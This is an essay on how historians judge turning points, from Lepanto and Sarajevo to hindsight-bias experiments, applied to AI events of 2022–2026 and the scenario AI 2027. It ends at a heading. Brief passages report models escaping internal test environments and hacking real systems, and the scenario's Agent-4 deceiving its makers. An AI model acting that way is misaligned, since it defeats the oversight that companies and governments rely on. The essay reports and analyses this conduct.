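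The French historian Fernand Braudel thought single events mattered much less. His history of the Mediterranean in the age of Philip II (1949) treats the past as moving at three speeds. Geography hardly changes in a lifetime, economies and societies change over generations, and battles and treaties come and go quickly, like foam on the tide. In 1571, for example, a Christian fleet destroyed most of the Ottoman navy at Lepanto, but the Ottomans had a new fleet by the following summer and took Tunis in 1574. Braudel drafted much of the book in a German prison camp, and later said he had needed to believe that history happened at a deeper level than the news he was hearing.

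In *What Is History?* (1961), E. H. Carr called speculation about what might have happened a parlour game, and he suspected the motives of people who played it. He observed that they play it with the Russian Revolution, which many of them wish had failed, but not with the Norman Conquest. He also discussed which causes matter, using the example of a road accident. Jones, driving home drunk in a car with bad brakes, comes round a blind corner and kills Robinson, who is crossing the road to buy cigarettes. Robinson would have lived if he hadn't smoked, but Carr thought only the drink, the brakes and the corner should count as causes, because dealing with them would prevent other deaths.

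That advice helps prevent road accidents, but it doesn't show that Robinson would have died anyway. Explaining why wars happen requires causes that recur, but judging whether one particular war had to happen also requires knowing the chance causes, like Robinson's cigarettes. Taylor and Carr were partly answering different questions, and a scenario whose outcome depends on one vote makes the kind of claim Taylor made.

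### When choices count for more than usual

Individual choices may also matter a great deal at some times and very little at others. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen define a critical juncture as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely than usual to affect the outcome. During a critical juncture, economic, cultural and organisational constraints loosen, so powerful people have more options. Their choices then set off self-reinforcing processes that narrow the options again.

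A critical juncture has to be short compared with its effects. A decade could be a critical juncture for something that happened a century later, but not for something that happened the next year. A juncture also has to be critical for something in particular, since a crisis that remakes a country's political parties may leave its courts unchanged.

Capoccia and Kelemen also distinguish critical junctures from tipping points. If a cause builds up for years before passing a threshold, the outcome becomes steadily more likely over that time, and a choice on the last day matters little more than earlier choices. In Yudkowsky and Soares's sketch, the ordinary Tuesday when AI systems become able to cut people out is a tipping point in this sense.

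To compare rival claims about which moment mattered most, Capoccia and Kelemen suggest a score:

criticalness = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. If a month of choices raises the probability of an outcome from 10% to 60%, and the outcome follows five years later, the score is about 1.4. If an hour of choices raises it from 90% to 95%, and the outcome follows five hours later, the score is about 0.08. Capoccia and Kelemen don't expect historians to calculate such scores, because nobody can assign the probabilities precisely. They offer the formula to make people state what they are claiming.

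One example is January 1933 in Germany, which the historian Henry Turner reconstructed in *Hitler's Thirty Days to Power*. Turner argued that by then Germany could no longer return to full democracy but could have had a military regime instead of Hitler's. The army could keep order, many officers disliked Hitler, and his party was losing votes. About a dozen men made the choices that put him in office and began a regime that lasted twelve years. Turner concluded from the documents that they had been free to choose otherwise.

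An event's fame is a poor guide to whether it was critical. Capoccia and Kelemen think an article of the Treaty of Rome, which took effect in 1958, mattered more than the European Court of Justice's two landmark rulings of 1963 and 1964. The court ruled that European law gives individuals rights they can use in national courts and that it overrides national law. But the court had a standing interest in extending its authority and a steady supply of cases, so it might well have made the same rulings later. The treaty article let national courts refer questions to the European court, which gave that court its cases and gave national judges a reason to support it. The article might easily never have existed. A junior German customs official had suggested it, and the governments that signed the treaty didn't foresee what it would do.

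### Events that change the rules

According to the review *Sewell on history* (2009), the historian William Sewell reserves the word "event" for the rare happenings that significantly transform structures. Structures here are the shared ideas and the resources that normally shape what people do. In *Eventful Archaeology*, Beck, Bolender and colleagues summarise his account in three phases. First comes a run of happenings that could have gone otherwise. This breaks the usual link between resources and ideas, and finally people connect them in a new way.

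Sewell's main case is the storming of the Bastille on 14 July 1789. Parisians had rioted many times before without starting a revolution in the modern sense. *Storming the Bastille, and what makes an event revolutionary* (2015) reproduces a passage in which Sewell argues that this time the National Assembly had declared the people sovereign, but was still struggling with the king and had not secured its own claim to speak for them. People could therefore interpret an attack on a fortress as an expression of the nation's will. Sewell thinks the modern idea of revolution, in which popular violence puts a new regime in place, came out of that interpretation. The fortress fell in an afternoon, but this became a turning point only afterwards, as politicians worked out what to call it.

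For Sewell, an event has to change something, but a critical juncture can leave everything as it was. Capoccia and Kelemen want historians to study these near misses, because a researcher who looks only at crises that led to change will misjudge what causes change. The Cuban missile crisis, which ended without a war, would be one example.

Together the two accounts suggest four tests for a turning point. There must be a clear break from the earlier course of events, as Sewell requires. Options that people had before must have closed or become much harder to take. An identifiable person or body must have made a choice that could have gone otherwise, and there should be evidence of the alternative. The effects must last much longer than the event. A decisive moment would have to pass all four tests, be brief, and settle most of what followed.

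### Sarajevo

On 28 June 1914 a group of conspirators waited along the route of Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, through Sarajevo. One of them threw a bomb, which bounced off the archduke's car and exploded under the next one. After a reception at the town hall, Franz Ferdinand decided to visit an injured officer in hospital. Nobody told the driver about the new route, so he took a wrong turn. When an official shouted at him, he stopped close to another of the conspirators, Gavrilo Princip, who shot the archduke and his wife. Within six weeks all the great powers of Europe except Italy were at war.

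Many accounts hold that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had not been shot in 1914, some other event could have started the war. Germany had an alliance with Austria-Hungary, and France had one with Russia. The armies were growing, and Germany planned to defeat France before Russia could fully mobilise, so its generals believed they couldn't wait once Russia began. Although A. J. P. Taylor was interested in blunders, he argued in *War by Timetable* (1969) that such plans helped turn a crisis into a war.

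Lebow, the political scientist who studied the missile crisis with Tetlock, has argued that no other event could have replaced the assassination of Franz Ferdinand as the trigger for the First World War. Franz Ferdinand was the most powerful opponent in Vienna of a war with Serbia, which the chief of the general staff had urged some 25 times in 1913 alone. The murder removed him and gave those who wanted war a pretext. It also shocked the German emperor, a friend of the archduke. Lebow adds that the danger was temporary, because by about 1917 Russia would have finished a programme of rearmament and railway building that would have made Germany's war plan unworkable. The German generals would then have had to reconsider.

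In the decade before 1914, the European powers got through serious crises over Morocco in 1905–06 and 1911, Bosnia in 1908–09 and the Balkans in 1912–13 without a general war. If each crisis had a 20% chance of starting one, all four would have ended peacefully about 41% of the time. If the chance was 60%, that would have happened less than 3% of the time. So it is hard to believe that just any serious crisis would have started a general war. But the crises weren't independent. Russia had backed down over Bosnia, and in 1914 its ministers felt they couldn't do so again.

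Lebow and his opponents also differ on how long the danger would have lasted. Suppose the archduke had survived and one crisis a year had followed, each with a 20% chance of general war. Europe would have had about an even chance of avoiding war if the danger ended after three years, and an 11% chance if it lasted ten.

| Test | If Lebow is right | If another crisis would soon have had the same result |
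|---|---|---|
| Clear break | Yes: the murder ended a peace that could have lasted | Partly: it fixed the date of a war that was coming |
| Options closed | Yes: the main opponent of war in Vienna was dead | Weak: few ways of avoiding war were left |
| A choice that could have gone otherwise | Yes: Princip's, and then those of several governments | Yes, but other leaders would have chosen much the same |
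| Lasting effects | Yes: four empires fell | The war had lasting effects, the murder few of its own |

Even on Lebow's account, Princip's shot did not settle whether a general war would follow. Germany promised Austria-Hungary its support on 5–6 July, Austria-Hungary sent Serbia an ultimatum on 23 July, and Russia ordered general mobilisation on 30 July. Any of these governments could have held back. Sarajevo was arguably a turning point, but over the next five weeks governments in several capitals made the decisions that led to general war, which makes July 1914 a critical juncture.

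### Sentences nobody could have written

On 29 June 1914 a newspaper could report that the archduke was dead, but not that his murder had led to a world war. The American philosopher Arthur Danto built an argument on this limit in the 1960s by imagining an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens the moment it happens, even in other people's minds, and writes it down at once. *What did Danto show?* explains that such a record would lack descriptions that depend on later events. In 1618 the chronicler could describe Protestant nobles throwing Catholic officials out of a window in the Defenestration of Prague, but could not write that the Thirty Years War had begun, because nobody knew how long the war would last.

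Danto used the term "narrative sentences" for sentences that describe one event by referring to a later one. Any statement that something was a turning point is a narrative sentence. Danto's argument rules out knowing that an event is a turning point when it happens, but people can still guess, and Risi, Sharma and colleagues tested how well guessing works in *Predicting history* (2019). According to Scientific American (2019), they used two million declassified cables that the US State Department sent between 1973 and 1979, along with a compendium of the 0.1% later judged most important. Risi and colleagues report that their machine-learning models found some of the important cables but also flagged too many others and missed many that later mattered.

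False alarms are hard to avoid when important cables are so rare. The compendium holds about 2,000 of the two million cables. A method that caught half of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would flag about 21,000 cables, of which only one in 21 would be important.

### Knowing how it ended

Once people know how an event ended, they tend to think the ending was easier to foresee than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff first measured this hindsight bias in experiments he published in 1975. In his *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, students read a 150-word passage about an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group got only the passage. Four other groups were each told that a different one of four possible outcomes had happened, so three of those groups read something false. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome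 had been, given the passage. The table shows the averages for 100 students in Jerusalem.

| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told that this one happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

The figures in the last column add up to 171%, although only one of the outcomes could have happened. Fischhoff ran six versions with four different events, and in all 24 comparisons the students who read that an outcome had happened thought it more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The outcome they read about also affected which facts they considered important. On a seven-point scale, students who read of a British victory gave 5.8 to the fact that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses, while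 those who read of a Gurkha victory gave it 4.1.

Trying to ignore the outcome hardly helped. In a second experiment, 80 students learned an outcome and had to answer as if they didn't know it, and the increase was still 9.2 points. In a third, 94 students guessed the answers of other students who had not known the outcome, and the increase was 8.7 points. Fischhoff concluded that people don't notice how much knowing the outcome has changed their view, which makes it hard for them to learn from surprises. Still, only about 2% of the students who knew an outcome called it certain.

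Attempts to repeat these experiments have had mixed results, with one success and two failures listed in FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications. The successful replication tested 890 people and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. The larger of the two failures, *Hindsight Bias* (2025), tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, with an effect of only 0.12 across all its comparisons. Fischhoff's own review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites evidence of the bias from many other settings, including medical diagnosis and court cases. The bias is probably real, but its size in the original task is uncertain. The review adds that warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they knew at the time might reduce it.

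### How specialists judged the missile crisis

In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Tetlock and Lebow studied people who analyse world politics for a living. Those who believed strongly in a general law of politics, and who liked to have questions settled, were more likely to deny that history had nearly gone another way. For example, someone convinced that nuclear weapons prevent wars between great powers has a reason to think the Cuban missile crisis was never very dangerous.

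Tetlock and Lebow also asked experts two questions about the crisis. The first was when a peaceful ending became inevitable, and how likely it was on each earlier day. The second was when every more violent ending became impossible, and how likely such endings were on each day before that. Since the crisis had to end in one of these two ways, the two probabilities for any day should add up to 100%.

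Some of the experts first split the violent endings into more specific ones, such as fighting that stayed around Cuba or fighting that spread. Their estimates for the separate endings added up to more than other experts gave to violence as a whole. As an invented example, someone might give 30% to violent endings overall, then 8% to each of six specific kinds, a total of 48%. If that person still gives 70% to peace, the probabilities add up to 118%.

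Describing alternative outcomes in detail makes them seem too likely, which is the reverse of hindsight bias, where knowing the real outcome makes the alternatives seem less likely than they were. Tetlock and Lebow therefore warn that the more effort experts put into imagining other worlds, the more they risk overrating how likely those worlds were. Their warning also applies to Lebow's own work on Sarajevo, since he later wrote a book about worlds in which the archduke survived.

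### Writing a turning point in advance

A scenario writer who has chosen an ending is in much the same position as Fischhoff's students. The earlier events start to look like causes, and the ending starts to look likely. A group that publishes scenarios could measure this effect by repeating the experiment with its own readers. All of them would read the same story up to the branch point, then some would get no ending and the rest would get different endings. The group would then ask every reader how likely each ending had been. If readers rated the ending they got as more likely than other readers did, the group would know how much of the story's persuasiveness came from the ending.

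Detail can mislead a writer too. Someone who works out three kinds of disaster in detail may give them more total probability than they deserve. A simple check is to write down a probability for disaster as a whole before starting, then compare it with the sum of the three afterwards.

The debate over Sarajevo also shows that a writer who makes one vote decisive has to explain why the same question won't come up again. Suppose a committee votes every month for six months on whether to continue or slow down, with even odds each time and nothing else changing. It would vote to slow down all six times only 1.6% of the time, so the first result would hardly matter. A vote to slow down is a turning point only if it changes the later odds, for example because the company shuts down the suspect system.

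If Danto is right, the characters in a scenario can't know which meeting is decisive. A realistic scenario would therefore include other meetings that seemed just as important, along with a few choices that nobody noticed. This matters most when officials use a scenario to prepare, because a plan that depends on everyone recognising the decisive moment may never be put into action.

Historians have to estimate how likely an outcome was before someone made a choice, even though they already know what happened. Scenario writers can publish beforehand how likely they think an outcome is under each option. If a writer gives human extinction a 70% chance after a vote to continue and 10% after a vote to slow down, the writer considers the vote a turning point. If the figures are 70% and 60%, the vote may still be dramatic, but most of the danger comes from other parts of the scenario.

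## Whether recent AI events were turning points

Journalists and investors have described many AI events since 2022 as turning points. The table applies the four tests from the historians' debate to six of these events. The entries for 2026 are provisional.

| Event | Clear break | Options closed | Choice that could have gone otherwise | Lasting effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (November 2022) | In public use, not in ability | Yes: holding a chatbot back became costly | Yes: OpenAI's, to release it | Yes |
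| DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) | In share prices, for some months | Few | Yes: DeepSeek's, to publish the weights | Some |
| Coding agents (early 2026) | No: a steep rise over a year or more | Partly: going back would be costly | No single one | Probably large |
| Pentagon's action against Anthropic (February 2026) | Yes | Unsettled: courts disagree | Yes, on both sides | Too early |
| AI proofs (September–November 2026) | Yes | Yes, for the problems solved | Partly: companies chose to pay for them | Yes in mathematics, too early elsewhere |
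| Weaknesses in cryptography (December 2026) | Too early | Too early | Partly: how to disclose them | Too early |

### ChatGPT and R1

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a research preview. Employees had bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and according to a later report in *The Atlantic* the highest guess was 100,000. ChatGPT had a million users after five days. By mid-February 2023 Microsoft had promised OpenAI billions of dollars more, and Google had announced a rival chatbot, Bard.

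Before ChatGPT, OpenAI was already selling software developers access to models of about the same ability. ChatGPT added a free web page where anyone could talk to one. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 and chose not to release it. So someone would probably have launched a popular chatbot within a year or two anyway, much as another crisis might have started the war of 1914. But a launch could also fail. Two weeks before ChatGPT, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, and withdrew it after three days because it invented facts, a fault ChatGPT shared.

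ChatGPT's release changed competition more than it changed what AI could do. In the summer of 2022 a company could hold back its chatbot without losing customers, but a year later it would have lost them to rivals.

DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released R1 on 20 January 2025. The model reasoned at length before answering, roughly matched OpenAI's o1, released the month before, and was free to download. Investors barely reacted for a week. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell 17%, and it lost about $590 billion in value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Many investors had heard that R1 cost under $6 million to train. That figure came from a paper DeepSeek had published a month earlier about V3, the model R1 was built on, and covered only V3's final training run.

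Nvidia's shares had recovered from their 17% fall by the end of June, and its customers did not buy fewer chips. Within two weeks of the fall, Alphabet and Amazon announced plans to spend about $75 billion and $100 billion that year, mostly on data centres. R1 had more influence on what companies publish. Altman wrote a few days after the fall that he thought OpenAI had been on the wrong side of history about open models, and the company released two open-weight models that August. DeepSeek could have kept R1's weights private, so its decision to release them passes more of the tests than the fall in share prices does.

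### Coding agents

Nobody can date the spread of coding agents to a day. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes only that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Anthropic dates its own coding agents to 2025–2026, followed by autonomous agents that run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. Astral Codex Ten, whose writer helped write *AI 2027*, credits that scenario with predicting the agents' rapid spread in early 2026.

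Claude's share of Anthropic's own code rose from a few percent before February 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026, which shows how a steady process can feel like a takeover. If the share started at 3% and the ratio of Claude's code to everyone else's grew by the same factor every month, that factor would have to be about 1.38. Claude's share would then have risen by one percentage point in the first month and by about eight in January 2026, just after it passed half. An engineer would have felt the change that winter, even though the ratio would have been growing at the same rate throughout.

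There was also no single choice, since thousands of teams decided separately how much work to delegate to AI agents. Reversing those decisions would be expensive for a company that has reorganised its work around agents, so companies did lose options, but gradually.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has a date and named decision-makers. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused any restrictions. At the end of February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label officials normally reserve for suppliers with ties to foreign adversaries. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

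Courts have since disagreed about the designation. In August a federal court in California ruled that one version of it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in mid-November that the appeals court's ruling still stood.

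If one judge had voted the other way, Anthropic would have won the appeal, much as two members changing sides would have reversed the 6–4 vote in *AI 2027*. But higher judges can still reverse the ruling. The designation did not stop Anthropic's growth. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion when it went public on 19 November, the largest initial public offering on record. The designation's lasting effect may be on other companies, if they conclude that they can't set conditions on military use. That would matter even if Anthropic eventually won in court, but nobody has measured this effect yet.

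### Proofs and encryption

The run of AI results in mathematics began in September with OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and continued in November with proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, posted on LessWrong by the user djbinder in early December, reported that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a full year was four.

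This is the clearest break of the six, and it can't be reversed. But it did not depend on any single proof. Without a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, people would have drawn much the same conclusion from the proof of VP ≠ VNP. The work also continued after each announcement. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic used Claude to cut the computer-checkable version of the Riemann proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. At 1,000 lines an hour for eight hours a day, reading the first version would take nearly nine working years and the second would take two working weeks. It is still unknown whether the surge will carry over to other sciences, because few of them can check an answer so easily.

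The cryptographic discovery is only days old. Over the last weekend of November, rumours spread among AI insiders that Anthropic had found a way to defeat encryption. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported the following Monday that some experts thought the claims were overblown or based on errors. By Thursday, according to *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026), three American agencies and a group of eight companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had issued statements urging everyone to move quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

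On Saturday 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the American government first. They named no algorithms, withheld their methods, and said there was no immediate threat to the public. Both companies plan to finish their own switch to the new standards in the first half of 2027. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery was new and valid.

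Outsiders can't yet tell how serious the findings are. The *Financial Times* reported that they do not break RSA-2048, a standard that online finance relies on, while the head of the internet company Cloudflare said there were worse things than breaking it. If the weaknesses eventually let someone read old messages, it will be too late to protect any encrypted traffic that a spy agency has already copied and stored. If everyone switches encryption methods in time, the episode may be remembered, like the year-2000 computer bug, as a scare that came to nothing, whether or not the preparations prevented the damage.

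### A threshold that Anthropic met by forecast

The nearest real counterpart to the scripted decision in *AI 2027* began with a threshold that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets for AI that automates AI research. The company could meet it with models able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Alternatively, Anthropic could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, plausibly in large part because of automated research, in a way that seems likely to accelerate further. At that rate, one year brings two years of progress, so if a normal year's gains equal a ninefold increase in the scale of training, a doubled year's equal an 81-fold increase.

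Anthropic revealed its position in stages, in successive versions of the prospectus for its share sale. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three of them. On 26 October the company wrote that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened, and that it might "imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it stated that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had written that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom.

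The crossing may have happened earlier. In an August report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company had plausibly crossed the line by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to settle by measurement. The November determination rests on forecasts, some of which Anthropic also withheld, so readers can't check it.

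Anthropic did not have to stop when it crossed the line. Until February 2026, its rule was to stop training at a threshold unless it could be certain that the AI would be safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Under the new policy, the company instead plans ambitious security research, complete logs of important AI development that AI systems will search for threats, regular alignment tests, and risk reports reviewed by at least one outside expert.

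Anthropic still promises in the policy to delay, but only if it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close. The delay would last until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained or no longer had a significant lead. A company in a close race will rarely have such evidence. If Anthropic had kept its old rule, meeting the threshold would have forced a real choice in November. The change in February may therefore have been the more important decision, although the company could also have judged its safeguards good enough or rewritten the rule later.

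### Calls for a slower pace

On 28 July more than 1,100 AI company employees signed an open letter asking the American government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodei (2026) made a similar call in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because AI had been advancing quickly since about the summer. Amodei wanted evaluators inside AI companies, joint control of the pace by democratic governments and industry, and coordination with China on safety, while keeping export controls. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, point out that METR was studying Anthropic when the essay appeared. METR's finding that the company's pace had nearly doubled came out eight weeks later.

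Anthropic had usually made its own restraint conditional on that of others. In June, according to Fortune (2026), it supported a pause only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the October prospectus to mean that, apart from accepting evaluators, the company would not slow down alone. Mowshowitz also took the company's core business plan to be recursive self-improvement, without which it expected to lose to rivals. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company had meanwhile promised a policy framework on the pace of research.

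On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a way to slow the most advanced development. Amodei still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable, arguing that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI's benefits are great. The same day, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. They suggested measuring that ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

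### What Anthropic undertook

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. ABC News reported that pretraining had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and Amodei said the delay would last longer if safety and security had not improved enough by then. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No incident prompted the decision.

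Some news stories described this as a pause in releasing a model. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) opens that way, but the passages it quotes describe separate, earlier steps. Anthropic had postponed some launches until it had better filters against misuse, and had limited its own employees' use of one model while it improved its monitoring. It had also given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture access similar to its staff's. Nolan adds that dozens of technical employees had moved to safety and security work, and that the company was moving more than 100 others from the teams that build its models.

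Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the abilities of later models. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. He argued that recursive self-improvement ranges from routine help with code to models that build their successors with no human involvement, and that the law needs a principled place to draw a line. A waiting period draws one by setting a date before which nobody may use a new model to improve later ones, a date that gradual progress in the technology doesn't supply by itself.

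A fixed wait also causes a proportionally larger delay as development gets faster. If each model helps build the next and a full cycle takes 60 days, a 14-day wait makes the cycle 23% longer. If AI shortens the cycle to 20 days, the same wait makes it 70% longer.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees. In the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues while the training run waits. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept to it throughout a takeoff, would delay full automation of AI research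 by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

Investors don't seem to have thought the announcement would cost Anthropic much. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, although the rumours about encryption may have contributed.

### Beside the committee's vote

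| | Committee vote in *AI 2027* | Anthropic in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Ten company and government representatives | The company |
| The question | Whether to keep using Agent-4 | Whether progress has doubled, and when to train the next model |
| What the public knows | A leaked memo | A prospectus and an essay, without most of the evidence |
| Evidence | Signs that one system is deceiving its makers | Forecasts of faster progress |
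| Rivals | One, two months behind | Several American companies within a few months, and Chinese ones usually 6–12 months behind |
| Chance to reconsider | Very little after a vote to continue | Yes, in January |

The prospectus doesn't identify who made the determination. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decisions on risk reports. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects most of the board, learn of those decisions afterwards. They must explicitly approve a report only when Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose. That rule is the closest thing in the policy to the committee in *AI 2027*, but it gives the government no vote.

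In the scenario, a single committee vote decides both whether the system is dangerous and whether to stop using it. Anthropic dealt with these questions separately. It announced that progress was accelerating without saying that any model was misaligned, and three weeks later it delayed a training run without giving the acceleration as a reason. The real events most like Agent-4's suspicious behaviour came earlier. CyberScoop reports that during the summer, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other companies escaped internal test environments, and some hacked into real systems. Those incidents added to the pressure for a slowdown, but no committee met to decide whether the companies could keep using the models.

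A pause also delays progress far less for Anthropic than for the committee in the scenario. At Agent-4's speed, pausing for a month means losing about four years of ordinary algorithmic progress. At twice the normal pace, pausing for six weeks means losing at most three months of it, and less if research continues. Anthropic can therefore wait and reassess, which the committee hardly can.

Amodei's proposed law could bring the two closer together. He wants the government to be able to block the training or internal use of models that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined process that avoids secretive judgement calls. Lifland supports giving the government this power but doubts that anyone can avoid disputed judgements while the science of risk assessment is so weak. He also thinks a domestic slowdown would not be enough, because making the risk very small would take many years and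 the American lead over China is much shorter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### What people could tell at the time

Most of these changes came in waves that involved several companies. Anthropic had a chatbot before ChatGPT came out, Google joined the run of proofs, and two laboratories found the weaknesses in cryptography. *AI's great divergence* (Basu, 2026) also reports that a week after Anthropic's determination, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6.2 Astra was its first released model to reach its own "High" threshold for self-improvement, which OpenAI compares to giving every researcher another highly capable engineer. That threshold is lower than doubling the pace of progress, but the disclosure suggests that Anthropic was not alone. Only the Pentagon's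 designation singled out one company, and a competitor took its place the same day.

People underestimated some of these events and overestimated others. OpenAI's staff greatly underestimated ChatGPT, and investors overestimated what R1 meant for Nvidia. Experts who dismissed the rumours about encryption had to reconsider within a week. Anthropic disclosed its own threshold in a paragraph of a share prospectus, where few people would have looked for a turning point.

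It is too soon to judge the cryptographic weaknesses, the court case or the threshold, and the proofs are too recent to know what they mean outside mathematics. Some evidence should come in January, when Anthropic will either start pretraining or extend the delay. Its framework on the pace of development is due by the 15th of that month. A single six-week delay would probably have little lasting effect if no other company copied it. If rivals adopted waiting periods, or Congress required them, the choices made in November would more plausibly count as a turning point.

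## How the authors say they chose their plots

No real committee has yet taken a vote like the one in *AI 2027*, so the best evidence for why the scenario has one is its writers' own account. They and several other scenario writers have explained parts of their method. They include some things because they expect them to happen (forecast), some because they make the story easier to write or read (craft), and some because of what they want readers to do with the scenario (purpose).

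### How the team wrote *AI 2027*

Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024, more than a year before publication, with some help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined in mid-2024, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. The AI Futures Project says on its website that the team wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until it reached an ending. It then scrapped the text and started again in the same way. The team writes that it wasn't trying to reach any particular ending. Working forwards makes it harder to pick an ending and then look back for its causes, though less so the second time, when the writers knew how the first version had ended.

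Lifland told AXRP that the team aimed to make the scenario as plausible as possible at its level of detail. On the main questions, such as whether alignment would fail and how far governments would get involved, the team tried to write what it thought most likely. It then had to fill in specifics that it knew were improbable, such as the extinction ending. Lifland thinks a misaligned AI would probably not kill everyone, and many of the writers put the chance close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. They were more confident that, in the story, people would have lost their chance to stop the AI by the end of 2027.

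The team also had a reason to include dramatic events that were unlikely in any given month. Suppose some kind of upheaval has a 3% chance of happening each month. It has a 60% chance of happening at least once in the 30 months from mid-2025 to the end of 2027, but a writer who always picks the most likely event for each month will leave it out. With ten independent kinds of upheaval, each with that monthly chance, a writer should expect about nine upheavals in that period, and the chance of none is about 1 in 9,000. Lifland thinks the team probably included too few such events. The arithmetic is a good argument for putting some surprises in a forecast, but not for any particular one. The leaked memo and the close vote may represent many possible crises, most of which would not end in a vote.

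Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, rewrote several drafts, including the final one, to make them more engaging. In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, an April 2025 episode of Patel's podcast, he said the team wanted to show, month by month, the steps between the clumsy AI agents of the time and superintelligence. They wanted the result to feel earned "in fiction writing terms", which he said was easy compared with also being right. He also said that the median outcome for a forecast like this is total humiliation.

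The rule that an ending should feel earned is a storytelling rule, much like Aristotle's rule for reversals. It encourages writers to choose events with visible causes, such as a memo that leads to a leak and then a vote. But Lifland credits Kokotajlo with the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative, so Alexander's rewriting probably changed how the story is told more than what happens in it.

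### Why there is one company

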